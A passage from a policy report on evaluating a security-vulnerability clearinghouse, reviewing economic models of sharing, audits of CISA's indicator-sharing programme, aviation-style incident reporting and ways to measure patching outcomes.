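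In their model, sharing does not always make firms safer, even if they keep to the agreement, because they may spend the savings on something else. In one of the paper's examples, a firm cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent, but the firm is still better off overall. Someone who evaluated that programme by counting only break-ins would judge it a failure.

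*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two firms sell competing products. Each decides how much to spend on security and how much security information to share with the other, then sets its price. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and frighten customers away. But customers also trust a firm more when they know its competitor is helping it prevent break-ins.

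A firm can benefit from sharing information that helps its competitor win customers, because a competitor facing more demand raises its price, and the firm that shared can then raise its own. Under these assumptions, each firm shares some of what it knows but never everything, and more sharing by one leads the other to share and spend more. Large firms and firms whose products are close substitutes gain most, because they have the most to lose from a price war. Customers therefore pay for some of the gain through higher prices.

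This result depends on customers knowing about the sharing and liking it. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm would share anything if sharing made customers less willing to buy from the competitor. The government has not published a list of Gold Eagle's members, so customers cannot reward a company for joining. It could easily change that by naming the members that agree to be named. The result on size is less encouraging for small utilities, which may need money or free help before joining is worth their time.

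Neither model quite fits unpatched flaws. A bank that finds one in a shared encryption library has its own reason to report it, because the maintainer's patch will protect the bank too. Banks are more likely to free-ride on the search itself, since each can leave that expense to the others. A clearinghouse that arranges who searches what could discourage this by showing members which of them have done their share.

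### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to exchange signs of attack, known as indicators, such as the addresses of malicious websites. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment, and the equipment then receives indicators automatically. The service is free and voluntary. The figures in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog.

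| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two contributors account for most of the changes in volume. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped contributing in 2022. A private cybersecurity company joined in March 2024, and that year it supplied 83 per cent of the indicators in the collection for federal agencies and 89 per cent of those in the collection open to everyone. The annual total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of the company's indicators twice. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.45 million.

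The programme costs about $1 million a month. At that rate, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to just over $1 in 2024, mostly because one company joined rather than because the programme became more efficient.

The fall in participation is harder to explain. An earlier audit, which The Record covered in 2024, blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep the organisations that supply data. CISA was still working on one a year later. CISA's own officials told the auditors about other obstacles:

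- Many security products did not properly support the formats that the programme uses.
- Participants could cope with the volume, but struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry.
- Some federal agencies would share only with other agencies or within their own sector, and others thought they had nothing unique to offer.
- Agencies had no dedicated money for the work.

The 2015 Sharing Act was in force throughout this decline. Its legal protections may have encouraged organisations to join, but they were not enough to keep them participating.

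The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that in 2019 and 2020 the number of participants rose by more than 15 per cent among federal agencies and 13 per cent among others, while CISA made limited progress on the quality of the information. The information was not always good enough to identify a threat and deal with it, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A year after the audited period, half the participants had left. The timing is consistent with participants leaving because they received little they could use, though the audits do not establish why each one left.

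CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones. It also stopped sharing classified indicators with companies after 2023, when it had sent 2,315 to a small group of infrastructure operators. CISA decided that the likely successes didn't justify the cost in technology and staff time. This weakens one of the main arguments for a government clearinghouse, that officials know things about attackers that companies don't, though the knowledge itself may still be valuable.

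Auditors have reached different verdicts on the same years. A joint report by several agencies' inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved in 2021 and 2022, according to MeriTalk, although volume in CISA's programme fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The joint report also covered other agencies, and sharing can improve in ways that volume does not capture. The critical audit based its case on only two figures, according to the SANS Institute, and neither the number of participants nor the number of indicators measures whether anyone blocked an attack.

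For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants what they thought of the service. Ten replied, all private organisations, and they found it useful. But the opinions of the other 125 are unknown, and organisations that value a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

### Industry centres and human contact

Since a presidential directive in 1998, the government has encouraged each critical industry to set up its own sharing centre. Nineteen technology companies announced one in January 2001. The early results were poor. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said they reported security incidents to a sector centre, while about 48 per cent said they told nobody.

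Banks have their own centre, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Its members run similar systems and attract similar criminals, so a warning from one bank is more likely to be useful to another than a warning from a national feed, and it doesn't need the sorting by industry that CISA's participants wanted. But membership does not guarantee that firms learn from each other. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments, suffered a major breach after making mistakes similar to those that had already exposed the retailer TJX. That breach is a reason for caution, but it does not show how many others the centre prevented.

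Leaks can damage these arrangements too. Gal-Or and Ghose report that the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT in January 2003, after accusing it of passing details of flaws to possible competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. Researchers and software makers evidently kept working with CERT/CC afterwards, so a coordinator can survive a loss of trust, at least if it already has a long record, which Gold Eagle does not yet have.

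CISA also passes threat information to companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which its staff work with industry. The inspector general's totals cover only the automated programme, so they would miss a company that left it but kept talking to CISA's analysts. Counting messages would also be a poor way to judge the Collaborative, since one conversation that leads a company to shut off an attacker's access is worth more than many outdated addresses. A better measure would be a log of each case in which a member acted on a warning, what the member did, and whether it would have known of the threat anyway. Members might exaggerate, but an auditor could check a sample of entries against the members' records.

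### What AI can borrow from aviation

NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety that people often suggest as a model for AI. Its most useful feature for this purpose is that NASA does not regulate airlines, so people who report mistakes are not giving them directly to the body that could punish them. Because of Treasury's role in Gold Eagle, banks that report mistakes there do face that problem.

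The comparison with aviation is also limited because an early public warning about a software flaw can help attackers. If two crews misread the same confusing runway sign, a safety office can warn every other crew at once without that risk. The aviation model therefore suits AI incidents better than unpatched flaws. For example, other developers could have learned from the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, and publishing that lesson would have been safe once the tests had stopped.

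Confidentiality is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. There are so many pilots that removing a name and flight number can hide who wrote a report. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so anyone in the industry might recognise a company from a description of its tests. An AI incident office could delay publication and combine similar cases, but it could not honestly promise developers the anonymity that pilots can expect.

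Finally, a pilot often knows that something went wrong, while an AI developer may have to search for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its records, months after some of them had happened. A confidential system makes people more willing to report incidents they know about, but it does not make developers search for others.

### What seems to help

The record suggests that participants stay when they receive information they can act on about their own systems, and when somebody keeps recruiting and supporting them. A programme is also steadier if it does not depend on one contributor. For Gold Eagle, these are reasons to send a hospital four warnings about software it uses rather than every confirmed flaw, and to track how much of the total comes from any single AI developer.

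These are reasonable guesses from weak evidence. Organisations that join sharing programmes probably have better security staff than those that don't, so fewer break-ins among members would not prove that sharing helped. Programmes also change in several ways at once. CISA upgraded its system in March 2022, the same year that its largest federal contributor stopped sharing, and nobody can separate the two effects using annual totals. Gordon and colleagues complained in 2003 that the data were mostly anecdotal and called for rigorous studies, but more than 20 years later the inspector general had only ten replies to work with.

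On 20 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity*, a study of how attackers and defenders use AI. The study found another gap in measurement, the lack of widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. Several of the experts GAO consulted also named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. The study lists 16 options for policymakers, including better sharing of threat information and checking the output of AI security tools before and during use.

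Gold Eagle relies on AI for its first sorting of reports, so it is important to check that sorting for errors. Staff could examine a random sample of the rejected reports by hand. If the software rejects 100,000 reports and staff find 20 serious flaws in a sample of 1,000, it has probably missed about 2,000 serious flaws, none of which would be found by checking only the accepted reports.

### Measures for an AI clearinghouse

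The following measures would all be useful to Gold Eagle, but each can make a programme look better or worse than it is.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports confirmed | Reports that describe a real security flaw, divided by all reports checked | Staff can raise it by putting off difficult cases |
| Duplicates avoided | Repeat reports that maintainers would have received, minus those they did receive | Nobody can observe the first number, and wrongly merging two flaws improves the result |
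| Time from report to patch | Median days from receiving a report to the patch's release | Leaving out unpatched flaws makes slow work look fast |
| Time from patch to installation | Median days until an affected system runs the patch | The best-run organisations are the easiest to measure |
| Exploitation before patch | Share of flaws that attackers use before a patch is out | Better detection makes the figure rise |
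| Returning submitters | Share of first-time submitters who report again within a year | A firm with nothing more to report looks like one that gave up |

The time to patch is especially easy to mismeasure. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no patch, and a median based only on patched flaws would leave them out. A better measure would be the share of flaws patched within 30, 60 and 90 days, counting only those reported at least that long ago. Unpatched flaws would then lower the share.

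Scans of the public internet can find web servers that lack a patch, as they did with PHP, but they usually cannot detect a pump controller on a private network. The clearinghouse could ask a fixed group of hospitals, water companies and small banks to report every few months whether they have installed the patches on the same short list. It should choose the group at random and pay for their time, since volunteers would probably have the best patching records.

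The figure for vulnerabilities exploited before a patch should come with a note on how thoroughly anyone looked for attacks. Without Amazon's decoy servers, the first attempted attack on PHP would probably have gone unnoticed, and the record would have looked better. A clearinghouse that persuades more companies to report the attacks they see should expect this figure to get worse at first.

To estimate how many duplicate reports it prevents, the clearinghouse could ask a sample of maintainers to count the repeat reports they receive before and after it starts handling their projects. These counts would include reports from people who never deal with Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse's own count of merged reports would overstate the benefit, because some of the senders might never have contacted the maintainer directly.

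A fall in the number of organisations that return to submit more reports may be the earliest sign of trouble. The measure should count organisations rather than reports, because one AI developer with thousands of findings could hide the departure of everyone else. Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that getting industry to take part could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges.

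### Comparing similar flaws

Even good measures can't show what would have happened without the clearinghouse. The share of the flaws Anthropic had reported that had a patch doubled between May and November 2026, and Gold Eagle opened in July. But the increase could also have come from better reports, more help from companies, or maintainers having had more time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes from Gold Eagle's effect.

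Comparing flaws inside and outside the clearinghouse avoids that mistake but introduces another, because the two groups will differ. Gold Eagle should be taking the cases hardest to fix. In the following hypothetical example, it handles 200 flaws and another 200 go directly to maintainers.

| Who maintains the software | Inside the clearinghouse: patched within 60 days | Outside: patched within 60 days |
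|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | 32 of 40 (80%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| Volunteers | 48 of 160 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The clearinghouse does better by ten percentage points with both paid staff and volunteers. Its total is 20 points lower only because four-fifths of its cases involve volunteers, who are slower to patch in either group. A real comparison would also have to match flaws by severity, the number of products affected, and whether the report came with a working proof and a suggested patch.

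A baseline is still necessary after that matching. Suppose volunteers patched 27 per cent of the kind of flaws the clearinghouse now takes and 20 per cent of the kind it leaves alone before it opened, perhaps because the flaws it takes are in better-known projects. Seven points of the ten-point gap would then predate the clearinghouse, and only three could be credited to it.

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should set a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Researchers can still reconstruct part of a baseline from CERT/CC's cases in VINCE, which go back to 2020, and public CVE entries and patch dates could fill some of the gaps. But they cannot recover everything this way. If nobody asked maintainers in June how many duplicate reports they were getting, asking them to remember in December will produce less reliable answers.

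A lottery would give the most convincing evidence of whether an engineer's help raises the patching rate. More flaws will probably qualify for help than Gold Eagle has engineers to send. It could assign engineers to the urgent flaws first, then choose at random among the rest. Every maintainer would still receive the report. If the true patching rates were 30 per cent with help and 20 per cent without, about 290 flaws in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The invented example above has only 40 flaws in two of its groups, too few to rule out luck.

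The lottery should choose whole projects rather than individual flaws. An engineer who fixes one flaw for an overloaded maintainer also frees that maintainer to work on other flaws. If some of those flaws were in the group without help, the comparison would miss this benefit. Choosing whole projects would require a larger trial, because flaws in the same project tend to have similar results. If Gold Eagle receives as many cases as CISA is preparing for, there should be plenty to choose from.

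An outside body should check the results. The public has eight years of figures on Automated Indicator Sharing largely because the 2015 Act required inspectors general to report to Congress every two years. That requirement ran only until September 2025. Congress could create a similar one for Gold Eagle and require the reports to cover patching times and include a comparison group, as well as count participants and the volume they share.
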